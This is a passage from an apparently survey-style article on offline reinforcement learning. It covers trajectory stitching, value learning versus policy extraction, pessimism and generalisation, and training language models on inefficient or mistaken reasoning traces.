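| $n$-step backups | 78 | 92 | 53 | 21 | 0 | 49 |
| SHARSA | 42 | 90 | 55 | 74 | 15 | 55 |
| TRL | 79 | 97 | 51 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| DCRL | 93 | 100 | 87 | 37 | 5 | 64 |

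DCRL has the best average, but SHARSA is still clearly better on the cube tasks. Those tasks are shorter than the humanoid maze, so length alone doesn't explain why they are hard. In the original study, SHARSA reached 71% on the 24-button puzzle after 5 million training steps, so DCRL's lead there is less decisive.

When Jeon and Lee trained the long segments before the short ones, success in the humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%. Random split points made almost no difference, at 92%. On ten standard tasks, DCRL averaged 68%, compared with 45% without the backups across trajectories and 39% without the recursion.

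They also measured the errors on a combination lock, using 64-step backups throughout. With 1,024 states, training in order gave no advantage. With 2,048, the unordered version's long-distance estimates were wrong by about 9 steps on average, as bad as those from $n$-step backups alone. The ordered version's error stayed nearly flat. Because the two versions have worst-case bounds of the same order, this supports the idea that the benefit comes from when information arrives.

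### GTRL, chance and unconnected places

Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, published the same month, identify two faults in TRL. The first is that TRL mistakes luck for choice. In their example, an action leads with equal probability to a place 1 step from the goal or to one 10 steps away. With $\gamma=0.99$, the true value of the action is

$$\tfrac12(0.99^2)+\tfrac12(0.99^{11})=0.938.$$

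TRL treats each recorded transition as one the agent can choose, so it chains together the lucky ones and values the gamble at $0.99^2=0.980$. If a guaranteed 5-step route, worth 0.951, were also available, TRL would wrongly choose the gamble. More data would not correct this, just as it doesn't help a return-conditioned policy in the long-shot game.

The second fault is that TRL trains values only for pairs of places on the same trajectory, so on the route map it never trains the value of E from A.

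GTRL adds an ordinary one-step backup, with a target of $\gamma\,Q(s',a',g)$ for the next recorded state $s'$ and action $a'$. It draws half of its training goals from the whole dataset. If a goal lies ahead on the same trajectory, GTRL takes the larger of the one-step target and the product. Otherwise, it uses only the one-step target. It also gives less weight to transitions that happened to land near the goal.

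These are average success rates in percent:

| Tasks | TRL | GTRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mazes with random teleporters | 33 | 42 | 38 |
| Five tasks with short trajectories | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Ten standard deterministic tasks | 55 | 73 | 54 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the goals drawn from other trajectories. Removing them cut success by up to 61 percentage points on the deterministic tasks, while the correction for luck had a smaller effect. In a large point maze with short trajectories, QRL scored 84%, and no other method, including GTRL, exceeded 34%.

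Neither DCRL nor GTRL would find the route from A to E on the map if it used an exact table of values. Both compute the target for the road from A to B using the next action on the same trip, the turn to C. Ordinary Q-learning finds the route because it takes the maximum over all the roads recorded at B. In a maze, one small movement hardly changes where a robot can go next, so the network can pool trips that pass through the same place and then separate.

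For places on different trajectories, GTRL also brings back the long chain of one-step backups, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. Their nineteen tasks did not include the billion-transition tests, so it is unclear how much this harms performance on the longest tasks. DCRL still assumes that actions have deterministic effects, because when effects are random, the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

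All three methods also need a goal to reach. The product rule works because the only reward comes on arrival, so the distance determines the value. A robot rewarded for running quickly, or a shop that earns money with each sale, collects reward along the way, so the distance to one final state doesn't determine the total. Park and colleagues leave the extension to general rewards as an open question.

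## Whether the value function or the policy is the weak point

Accumulated error in learned values explains many failures on very long tasks. On shorter tasks, a learner can have good values and still act badly. This doesn't happen on the route map, where the driver compares two or three Q-values and takes the road with the highest. But a robot arm has infinitely many possible actions, so most methods add a step called policy extraction, which trains a second network, the policy, to output actions with high values. The policy then has to act in states that neither network saw in training.

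### Separate data for the values and the policy

Most researchers used to blame poor results on the value function. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training the value network and the policy network on different amounts of data. If giving one network more data raised the score, that network had been limiting performance. The study used only methods that finish learning the values before extracting a policy from them, so that every extraction method could start from the same values. It took 15,488 training runs on eight simulated tasks.

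They compared three extraction methods. One was advantage weighting, the weighted cloning that implicit Q-learning uses. The value-gradient method, like Fujimoto and Gu's, raises the Q-value of the policy's action under a cloning penalty. Best-of-samples draws several actions from a clone and takes the one with the highest Q-value. These are some of the scores, averaged over all amounts of data:

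| Task | Source of values | Advantage weighting | Value gradient | Best of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, exploratory data | Implicit Q-learning | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walking robot, exploratory data | One-step evaluation | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Ant maze, any goal | Contrastive RL | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Ant maze, one goal | Implicit Q-learning | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Ant maze, one goal | One-step evaluation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
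| Robot arm with camera images | Implicit Q-learning | 23 | 20 | 14 |

For the walking robot, switching from advantage weighting to the value gradient roughly doubled the score, while the source of the values made little difference. The value gradient did better than advantage weighting, or about as well, in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and values. The source of the values mattered more in the ant maze with one goal, where values that describe the recorded behaviour were useless with every extraction method. The data for this maze contain long, suboptimal trips with a reward only at the goal.

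Advantage weighting has trouble exploiting a good value function because it can only imitate recorded actions. Suppose the recorded actions in some state are 0 and 1, and the Q-value of an action $a$ is $-(a-2)^2$, so the best action is 2. A weighted clone that outputs one number gives a weighted average of 0 and 1, which never exceeds 1. A policy that maximises the Q-value minus the average squared distance from the recorded actions outputs 1.25, which is better. It finds this action only if the learned Q-value, like the true one, keeps rising for actions above 1, so this stronger extraction method relies more on the value function's generalisation.

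Weighting also reduces the effective number of training examples, and the weighted policy overfitted badly on the smallest maze dataset. Because the weights are always positive, if every state occurs only once in the data, a large enough network can minimise the weighted loss by reproducing every recorded action, including the bad ones, just as plain cloning does.

### Errors in states the policy reaches by itself

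Park and colleagues then measured how far a policy's actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: the training data, held-out recordings, and the states the policy itself reached. They trained agents offline with implicit Q-learning and then let them keep learning by trial and error on six tasks. In many of the tasks, only the error in the policy's own states fell. That error was the best predictor of performance. They concluded that offline methods often already chose good actions in recorded states, and that performance depended mainly on what the policy did in other states.

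Distance from the expert's action is an imperfect measure of a policy's error. If several actions are good, a policy can choose one far from the expert's and still be right. A policy that has already made a mistake also ends up in unusual states, so a large distance there is partly a result of the earlier mistake.

A smaller experiment with goal-conditioned cloning is more convincing. The clone received its position in a maze in one of two encodings, each of which could be converted exactly into the other. The errors on training and held-out states were nearly identical, but one encoding led to much better performance. The data and the objective were the same, so the difference came from how the network generalised.

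They suggest two remedies. One is to collect data with more varied states, even if the actions are worse. In an ant maze and a pen-handling task, adding noise to an expert's actions generally improved the learned policy. The other is to correct the policy's action during use,

$$a\leftarrow a+\beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a),$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the correction. This improved performance on many of the eight tasks tested, although the value function stayed fixed. The value function therefore contained useful information about the test states that the policy had not learned.

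These findings date from 2024, before the experiments with a billion transitions showed how badly learned values can fail on longer tasks. But extraction is still difficult, partly because many robot policies are now diffusion models or the closely related flow models. These generate actions step by step, and it is hard to adjust that process towards higher values. *DeFlow* (2026) leaves such a model intact and trains a small correction to its output. *Q-Flow* (2026) uses values for the intermediate steps to steer the generation. On its harder tests, *Q-Flow* still uses pessimistic value learning and larger ensembles of value networks, so better extraction has not replaced precautions against errors in the learned values.

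### Improving a general robot policy

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) compared extraction methods on a much larger model. They started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model that could already pick up household objects in simulated homes about 30% of the time. They trained it on between 1 and 144 tasks, each a combination of an object and a scene. Training usually took ten rounds. In each round, the robot attempted every task 20 times and the researchers updated the system with the results.

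The main comparison involved three methods:

- **Filtered imitation** clones the successful attempts.
- **Choosing among samples** leaves the policy unchanged. It generates 32 short action sequences and executes the one that a critic, a learned Q-function, rates highest.
- **Training against the critic** changes the policy itself. The algorithm generates a group of actions in each recorded state and makes those that the critic rates above the group's average more likely.

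On a single training task, choosing among samples beat filtered imitation by 26 percentage points, and training against the critic beat it by 53. With more tasks, choosing among samples led by 15 to 21 points and training against the critic by 43 to 50. In a separate test, advantage weighting and training against the critic both generally outperformed filtered imitation combined with choosing among samples.

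This version of advantage weighting computed its weights by comparing 32 sampled actions in each state, whereas the earlier version used only the recorded actions. That difference may explain why it got a good result despite the 2024 advice to avoid advantage weighting.

Training on one task made the robot worse at picking up new objects. As the number of tasks grew, the critic-based methods overtook the original model, by up to 58 points in new scenes and 39 points with new objects. Filtered imitation on 64 tasks ended 10.6 points below the original model on new objects. Part of this loss came from updating the whole network, whereas training against the critic updated only the part that generates movements. Restricting filtered imitation to that part reduced the loss to 2.2 points but also removed most of the gain on the training tasks.

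Choosing among a fixed policy's samples gives the clearest evidence about generalisation, because any improvement on a new object has to come from the critic's ability to rate actions for it. Success with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when the training tasks grew to include similar shapes such as soap dispensers. Training the policy against the critic was the best method overall, but it reached only 12% on the bottles, well below the original model. Changing the policy can therefore damage skills that are far from the new training tasks.

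Training the critic on temporal-difference targets also gave larger and more consistent improvements than training it on Monte Carlo returns. The critic used to choose among samples evaluated the policy that had collected the data, and its targets did not include a maximum. The improvement therefore came from picking the best sample and repeating the cycle with new attempts.

These new attempts limit what we can conclude from the study about learning from fixed data. If the critic overrates an action, the robot tries it and the next round corrects the estimate. The study was also done entirely in simulation, on tasks that had much in common. On LIBERO, a benchmark with less closely related tasks, neither filtered imitation nor choosing among samples improved performance on unseen tasks, and filtered imitation lost much more of the original ability than choosing among samples did. A critic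 trained on 64 tasks started ahead on new ones, but a critic trained from scratch caught up after one more round and then did better.

### The case for mild pessimism

Offline learners can't test an overrated action, so they use pessimism instead. Some researchers argue that current methods are too pessimistic and rule out useful actions that are rare or missing in the data. In *ISEP* (Chen, Zhu and Ji, 2026), the state value $V$ is trained partly on recorded actions and partly on actions that the current policy proposes:

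$$L_V=(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[L^{\kappa}(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big]+p\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;\hat a\sim\pi}\big[(Q(s,\hat a)-V(s))^2\big],$$

where $L^\kappa$ is the expectile loss. With $p=0$ this is the value loss of implicit Q-learning. A larger $p$ gives more influence to values that the data may not support.

The policy also learns from a mixture of recorded and proposed actions. Averaging the two could produce an action worse than either. For example, if one action passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the average hits it. ISEP avoids this by choosing one kind of action at random for each update.

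On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, a simple version of ISEP averaged 84.0 and a version with a flow policy averaged 91.5, compared with a published 77.0 for implicit Q-learning. Values of $p$ between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best on the tasks tested, and training diverged at values of 0.9 and above.

The toy examples are weaker evidence that the method finds good actions outside the data. In one, the data cover a square evenly and the best action is at its corner. In the other, 10% of the recorded actions already lie in the best region. These examples show that the method can favour good actions that are rare or at the edge of the data, which is useful but easier than finding good actions that are missing from the data.

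Chen and colleagues also prove that the learned value stays at or below the optimal value if

$$p\le\frac{\delta}{V_{\max}-V^*(s)+\delta}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the amount by which the estimate from recorded actions is assumed to fall short of the optimal value $V^*(s)$, and $V_{\max}$ is twice the highest possible return. If rewards are never negative, $V_{\max}-V^*(s)$ is at least the highest possible return. The theorem then requires a shortfall of at least 43% of that return for $p=0.3$, and at least 100% for $p=0.5$. The settings that worked best in practice therefore probably fall outside the theorem's safety guarantee.

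### Pessimism and symmetry

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the structure of pessimism matters more than its amount. They study new situations rather than new actions. Their main example is a two-jointed arm whose shoulder can be anywhere on a circle and whose hand has to reach the centre. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which torques are best, so the optimal Q-values are the same in every rotated copy of a state. The learner trains with the shoulder at four positions, 90° apart, and is tested at other angles.

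The first theorem concerns a network trained to reproduce a given set of pessimistic Q-values. The theorem assumes that these values are the same in all rotated copies of a training state, and that the best action's value exceeds the others by a large enough margin. Then, with high probability, the network also chooses the best action at angles it was not trained on, however far the given values are below the true ones.

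The second theorem says that milder pessimism can do worse if it breaks the symmetry. The proof uses a problem with three actions. Action 1 ends the episode and earns 1, while the other two earn nothing and leave the agent where it was. With a discount of 0.9, the true values are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 at every angle. Now subtract 1 from different wrong actions at different angles:

| Angle | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
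|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (trained) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° (trained) | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180° (trained) | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270° (trained) | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 45° (new) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.11 |

Action 1 is best at all four training angles. But from one training angle to the next, the values of actions 2 and 3 move a quarter of the way round a circle, and a very wide network approximately continues this pattern between them. At 45°, its value for action 3 is higher than its value for action 1, so the agent repeats action 3 forever and gets no reward. None of the training values is too high, but together they produce an overestimate at this new angle. This happens only if the asymmetric penalty is large enough, so the theorem doesn't show that every small asymmetry is harmful.

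The proofs make strict assumptions. The network is infinitely wide, the training states are those that an optimal policy visits, and an exact symmetry links them to the test states. The learner is also given the pessimistic values instead of estimating them from data.

One step in the proof of the first theorem needs a further condition. The theorem requires a margin that depends on the magnitude of the training values. The proof bounds this magnitude by that of the true values because pessimistic values are lower, but a lower value can have a larger magnitude, as −100 does compared with 1. If the training values are very negative, the required margin may therefore grow with the amount of pessimism.

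Weltevrede and colleagues tested the idea on the arm with an ordinary network and 50 runs per setting. These are the average returns at new angles, where the best possible is about 1:

| Largest amount subtracted | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric pessimism | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric pessimism | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The pattern agrees with the theorems, but not all of the final drop is a failure to generalise, because at the largest asymmetric penalty the return at the training angles also fell, to 0.51. The symmetric penalty applied only to wrong actions, which made the right one stand out more, whereas pessimism in offline learning applies to actions missing from the data, which may include the right one.

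They then trained complete offline methods on ten trajectories from a single shoulder position. Implicit Q-learning scored 0.49 at other angles with expert data and 0.32 with poor data. When the policy also trained on copies of the data rotated by 90°, 180° and 270°, the scores rose to 0.94 and 0.61. A consistency loss, which penalises the policy for giving different outputs for a state and its rotated copy, raised them to 0.98 and 0.85. With conservative Q-learning, the consistency loss clearly outperformed the rotated data only with expert data.

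Enforcing the symmetry in the value function alone did not help implicit Q-learning. The policy is a separate network, and it was still trained only on the recorded shoulder position. This fits the 2024 finding that policies often fail in unfamiliar states even when the values contain useful information. Both remedies require the user to know the symmetry in advance.

The two views of pessimism are compatible. ISEP is meant to make better use of rare or unrecorded actions in familiar states, whereas the symmetry argument is about familiar actions in unfamiliar states. A method could be less pessimistic about actions and still fail when the scene is rotated.

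### When values leak through walls

Value functions can also generalise badly by themselves. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, mapped the values that an ordinary network learned for a maze. The network gave high values to states just across a wall from the goal, although the route from them to the goal was long. It treated places close in a straight line as close in travel time.

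To find the cause, they took two methods and trained each one's network with the other's objective. A quasimetric network reduced the leakage even when trained with the ordinary temporal-difference objective, but the quasimetric method's objective failed with an ordinary network. For this problem, the form of the network mattered more than the objective. On robot-arm tasks, however, the quasimetric method's objective gave success rates near zero, while temporal-difference learning still worked.

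Their own network sets the value to minus the distance between two learned representations,

$$V(s,g)=-\|\varphi_S(s)-\varphi_G(g)\|,$$

with separate encoders $\varphi_S$ for states and $\varphi_G$ for goals. They train it with temporal differences and an expectile loss. The full method also uses subgoals and a penalty on abrupt changes in value, and it had the best result on 20 of 22 OGBench datasets. In a separate comparison on four datasets, the new network did better than the alternatives under the same objective, so it contributed some of the gain.

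### Better objectives or better generalisation

The evidence for better objectives is strongest when successful behaviour is rare or far from the reward. In the ant maze with one goal, no extraction method could make up for values that described only the recorded behaviour. The robot comparison also favours an explicit objective, because filtered imitation improved less by learning from its successful attempts than the critic-based methods did by learning from all of their attempts.

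When a policy does well in recorded states but fails elsewhere, better generalisation is more likely to help than a more accurate value function. The two encodings of maze position and the rotated arm are good evidence for this, because performance changed a great deal while the method stayed the same. More accurate values in the recorded states would not have given the policy the right actions at a new angle.

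An objective can also provide the examples from which a policy generalises, as Lawson and colleagues' partly bootstrapped goals did in the mazes. On manipulation tasks, the same method raised the average success rate of a goal-conditioned behavioural cloning policy from 13% to 52%.

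## Language models trained on inefficient or mistaken reasoning

Reasoning in writing is the same kind of decision problem for a language model as control is for a robot. The state is the question plus everything written so far, an action is the next step of reasoning, and the reward usually comes at the end, when a program checks the final answer. Supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on written solutions, is behavioural cloning. A recorded chain of reasoning, or trace, may reach the right answer with wasted steps, or it may contain errors.

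### Inefficient traces that teach better

Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, studied wasted steps in isolation. They generated random graphs with up to seven layers, up to six nodes per layer and edge costs from 1 to 5. The model reads a graph, writes a trace and then gives the lowest-cost path from the first node to the last. Each step of a training trace states a partial path and its correct total cost. No step extends a path after a lower-cost path to the same node has appeared, so every training trace leads to the best answer.

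The traces differ in search order. The program that writes them picks the next edge to explore with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the edge's layer and $\eta$ is the efficiency setting. At $\eta=+5$ it finishes each layer before starting the next, which is the most efficient method and takes 33 steps on average. At $\eta=-5$ it always extends the deepest path and must redo later parts when it finds a shorter path to an earlier node, which takes 58 steps. At $\eta=0$ the order is random and the search takes 43 steps on average.

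The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on each kind of trace. With the same number of training tokens, the model trained on depth-first traces ($\eta=-5$) was the most accurate on new graphs, followed by the layer-by-layer model and then the random one. The depth-first model led despite training on about a third fewer graphs, and its lead was larger when the models trained on equal numbers of graphs.

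Length alone doesn't explain this. Writing every layer-by-layer step twice made the traces longer than the depth-first ones but reduced accuracy only slightly. Repeating steps at random reduced it more. When the model trained on those random repeats always chose the most probable token, it fell into loops, wrote 231 steps on average and found the best path 18% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it found the best path 81% of the time. Low temperature therefore hurt this model, although it had helped the chess models outplay their demonstrators.

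Alberghi and colleagues attribute the results to how predictable the next token is. A depth-first step usually continues the path from the previous step, while a layer-by-layer search keeps jumping between paths. The models' average confidence in the next token was highest for depth-first traces and lowest for random ones.

This is plausible, but the experiment mixes inefficiency with randomness. In every setting, the program chose at random among partial paths of equal length, and a layer-by-layer search has many such ties. If twelve edges are tied, even a perfect predictor can give the recorded one a probability of only 1/12. Layer-by-layer traces that broke ties in a fixed order would be efficient and predictable, and might have done as well as the depth-first ones.

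The depth-first model learned to give better answers and to search more reliably, but not more efficiently. Both models eventually wrote mostly perfect traces in the order they had been shown, although the layer-by-layer model still sometimes extended a path that a lower-cost one had replaced. The depth-first models often improved suddenly early in training, when the share of steps whose cost matched the path rose from 33% to 97%. Every demonstration already ended in the best answer, so these models couldn't give better answers than their data.

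### Imitating a search, then improving it

Two studies from 2024 tried to go beyond the recorded search. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They recorded 500,000 searches by simple programs, and only 57% of the searches found a solution. A model trained on these searches solved 51% of new problems. The same model trained only on correct solutions, one for each of the 500,000 problems, solved 26%.

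That gain came entirely from imitation, and the model was still slightly less accurate than the programs it imitated. The researchers then had the model attempt the training problems, kept the successful attempts and fine-tuned it on them. Three rounds of this added about 5 percentage points, and reinforcement learning with a reward for correct, short searches added about 6. The improved models also solved about 36% of a sample of training problems on which the recorded search had failed, though another of the programs might have solved many of those. They solved about 4% of the problems that none of the programs could solve, which is better evidence of new ability.

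Comparing 51% with 26% gives the searching model an advantage, because it can try many combinations in one answer. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, gave both kinds of model equal computing time during testing. The solution-only model used it to produce many separate answers, and succeeded if any of them was right. It did better than the searching model on Countdown but worse on Sudoku.

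The searching model, trained by imitation, solved about as many Countdown problems as its demonstrator, a depth-first program that solved 57% of them, and making the network larger didn't help. Qin and colleagues then trained the model on the same problems with reinforcement learning, sampling several answers to each and making the better-scoring ones more likely. This raised its success rate past the demonstrator's, to nearly 70%.

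Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, began with a better demonstrator, the search algorithm $A^*$, which always finds a shortest plan. They trained models on its traces for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They then sampled 32 traces per training puzzle from the model, and kept the shortest if it ended in an optimal plan and was shorter than the recorded trace. Fine-tuning on these traces gave a model they call Searchformer. The last column shows how long the $A^*$ traces were relative to the model's, so a figure above 1 means that the model searched more efficiently:

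| Training | Solved | Solved optimally | Relative length of $A^*$ trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 90.3% | 86.8% | – |
| Imitation of $A^*$ traces | 92.5% | 90.8% | 0.92 |
| One round on its own shorter traces | 95.5% | 93.5% | 1.06 |
| Three rounds | 95.5% | 93.7% | 1.34 |

Imitation improved the answers somewhat but made the search no shorter than that of $A^*$. The shorter search came entirely from the selection step, which explicitly favours short traces even though the training loss is ordinary cloning. Selection also requires varied traces, so Lehnert and colleagues had $A^*$ break ties at random when producing the original ones. The gains in accuracy are less certain, because the test had only 200 puzzles. A solution-only model about four times as large as the imitator solved as many puzzles, though fewer of them optimally.

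*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) combines the two kinds of Countdown data. It gives the model the first steps of an optimal solution as a hint, lets it search from there, and fine-tunes it on the results.

### Credit for single steps in wrong solutions

A wrong solution to a mathematics problem often contains several sound steps before the mistake. Cloning the whole solution teaches the mistake, while penalising all of it also discourages the sound steps. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, instead estimate the value of each step. Let $Q_i$ be the chance of reaching the right answer after the first $i$ steps, which they estimate by letting the model finish the solution several times. The advantage of step $i$ is then

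$$A_i=Q_i-Q_{i-1}.$$

Suppose the chance of success is 60% at the start, 65% after the first step, 62% after the second and 8% after the third. The third step has an advantage of −0.54, so it is the step training should discourage.

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one. Ordinary DPO, which pairs whole correct answers with whole wrong ones, did no better than supervised fine-tuning. A per-step version cuts off each wrong solution after its worst step and uses what remains as the rejected text. This improved accuracy as much as collecting eight times as many synthetic problems would have. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions improved it as much as doubling the number of problems would have.

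Setlur and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method has the same solution as weighted cloning, with weight $e^{A_i/\beta}$ on each step, so it is a form of one-step improvement. The proof requires the preferred and rejected texts to share every step before the one being compared. The version that produced the eightfold figure doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem explains its success only approximately.

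Training on correct solutions can also harm a model, because a program that checks only the final answer accepts solutions with irrelevant or wrong steps. When the researchers inserted such steps into correct solutions, the model trained on them did worse than the model that had generated the solutions. Per-step training with negative examples then raised accuracy by more than 6%.

The method's success depends on the model from which training starts. In a path-finding task, one model had memorised the decisive step of each training problem. Because its continuations succeeded on those problems, the step's estimated value was already high, and per-step training did not improve the model's performance on new problems.

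### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. Models trained with RL generalised to changed rules and unfamiliar images, but models trained with SFT mostly did not. The paper also found that using SFT before RL helped, because it stabilised the format of the model's output.

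Later work disputes the general claim. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that plain fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning when the data are suitable, and that reinforcement learning often stalls in harder domains unless it starts from strong demonstrations. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), the earlier experiments are hard to compare because some did not use long reasoning traces and others trained only briefly.

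Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have matched data the most carefully so far, in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem gave similar results in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks.

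Reinforcement learning, however, had used eight attempts per problem. When the researchers gave fine-tuning the same number of correct attempts, about 39,000, it came close to reinforcement learning. When they also trained the model to imitate about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers, fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning or better. They suggest that the wrong attempts still contain useful steps. Larger datasets also covered more of the rare solution methods, which proved useful on other tasks.

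The gain from wrong attempts may be compatible with the finding that bad steps do harm. Setlur and colleagues deliberately inserted steps that usually led to failure and measured performance in mathematics, whereas the gain appeared mainly on tasks outside mathematics.

Cloning on the best dataset outperformed reinforcement learning, but 90% of that dataset's solutions came from the model that reinforcement learning had already improved. The result therefore shows that cloning can pass on an improvement and even add to it, though much of the original improvement came from the reward. Hou and colleagues also matched only the number of attempts, so the two methods did not learn from identical traces.

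Some of the measured generalisation may reflect differences in output format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions scored 1%, far below what guessing would give, probably because the scoring program often didn't accept the form of its answers. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on only ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. A model can't have learned correct mathematics from those examples, so they must have changed how it used what it already knew.

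### Stitching steps from several solutions

Unlike two trips on the route map, which can meet at B, two written solutions never return to the same state once they differ, because the state includes all the earlier text. Combining them requires judging whether a step from one still makes sense beside steps from the other.

Miles, Toker and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling with Diffusion Language Models via Reward-Guided Stitching*, do this without any training. A diffusion language model, which fills in many words in parallel, quickly writes four rough solutions. A process reward model, a network trained to judge single steps, scores every step. The method keeps the whole of the best solution and all high-scoring steps from the others, and arranges them by their original positions. A conventional language model, the solver, reads this collection and works out the final answer. These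 are the accuracies in percent on school problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH500):

| What produces the answer | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| One diffusion solution | 78.8 | 37.6 |
| Majority vote | 85.1 | 42.0 |
| Solver with the best solution | 90.1 | 49.2 |
| Solver with the best solution and other high-scoring steps | 91.5 | 54.2 |

Stitching itself accounts for the difference between the last two rows, 1.4 points on the easy problems and 5 on the hard ones. Most of the improvement over a single diffusion solution came from choosing a good solution and adding a second model. The advantage of stitching is speed, because the second model does better alone if it has more time. It scored 64% on MATH500 when it wrote out its own reasoning, and 70% when the reward model picked the best of four attempts, but took about twice as long.

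The reward model scores each step in the context of the solution it came from, so a high-scoring step may not fit the steps it is later combined with. The solver has to resolve any conflict. In 8 of the 26 problems where the collection included at least one wrong step, the solver still found the right answer.

Miles and colleagues also examined 50 wrong answers on MATH500 by adding one missing step and running the solver again. In 7 cases the necessary step was in none of the four solutions, and in only one case the reward model had rejected it. In 40 cases no single added step corrected the answer. They conclude that the main problem is incomplete exploration by the diffusion model. The 40 cases could also be explained by a solver that can't use a disjointed collection of steps, and adding one step at a time can't distinguish between these explanations.
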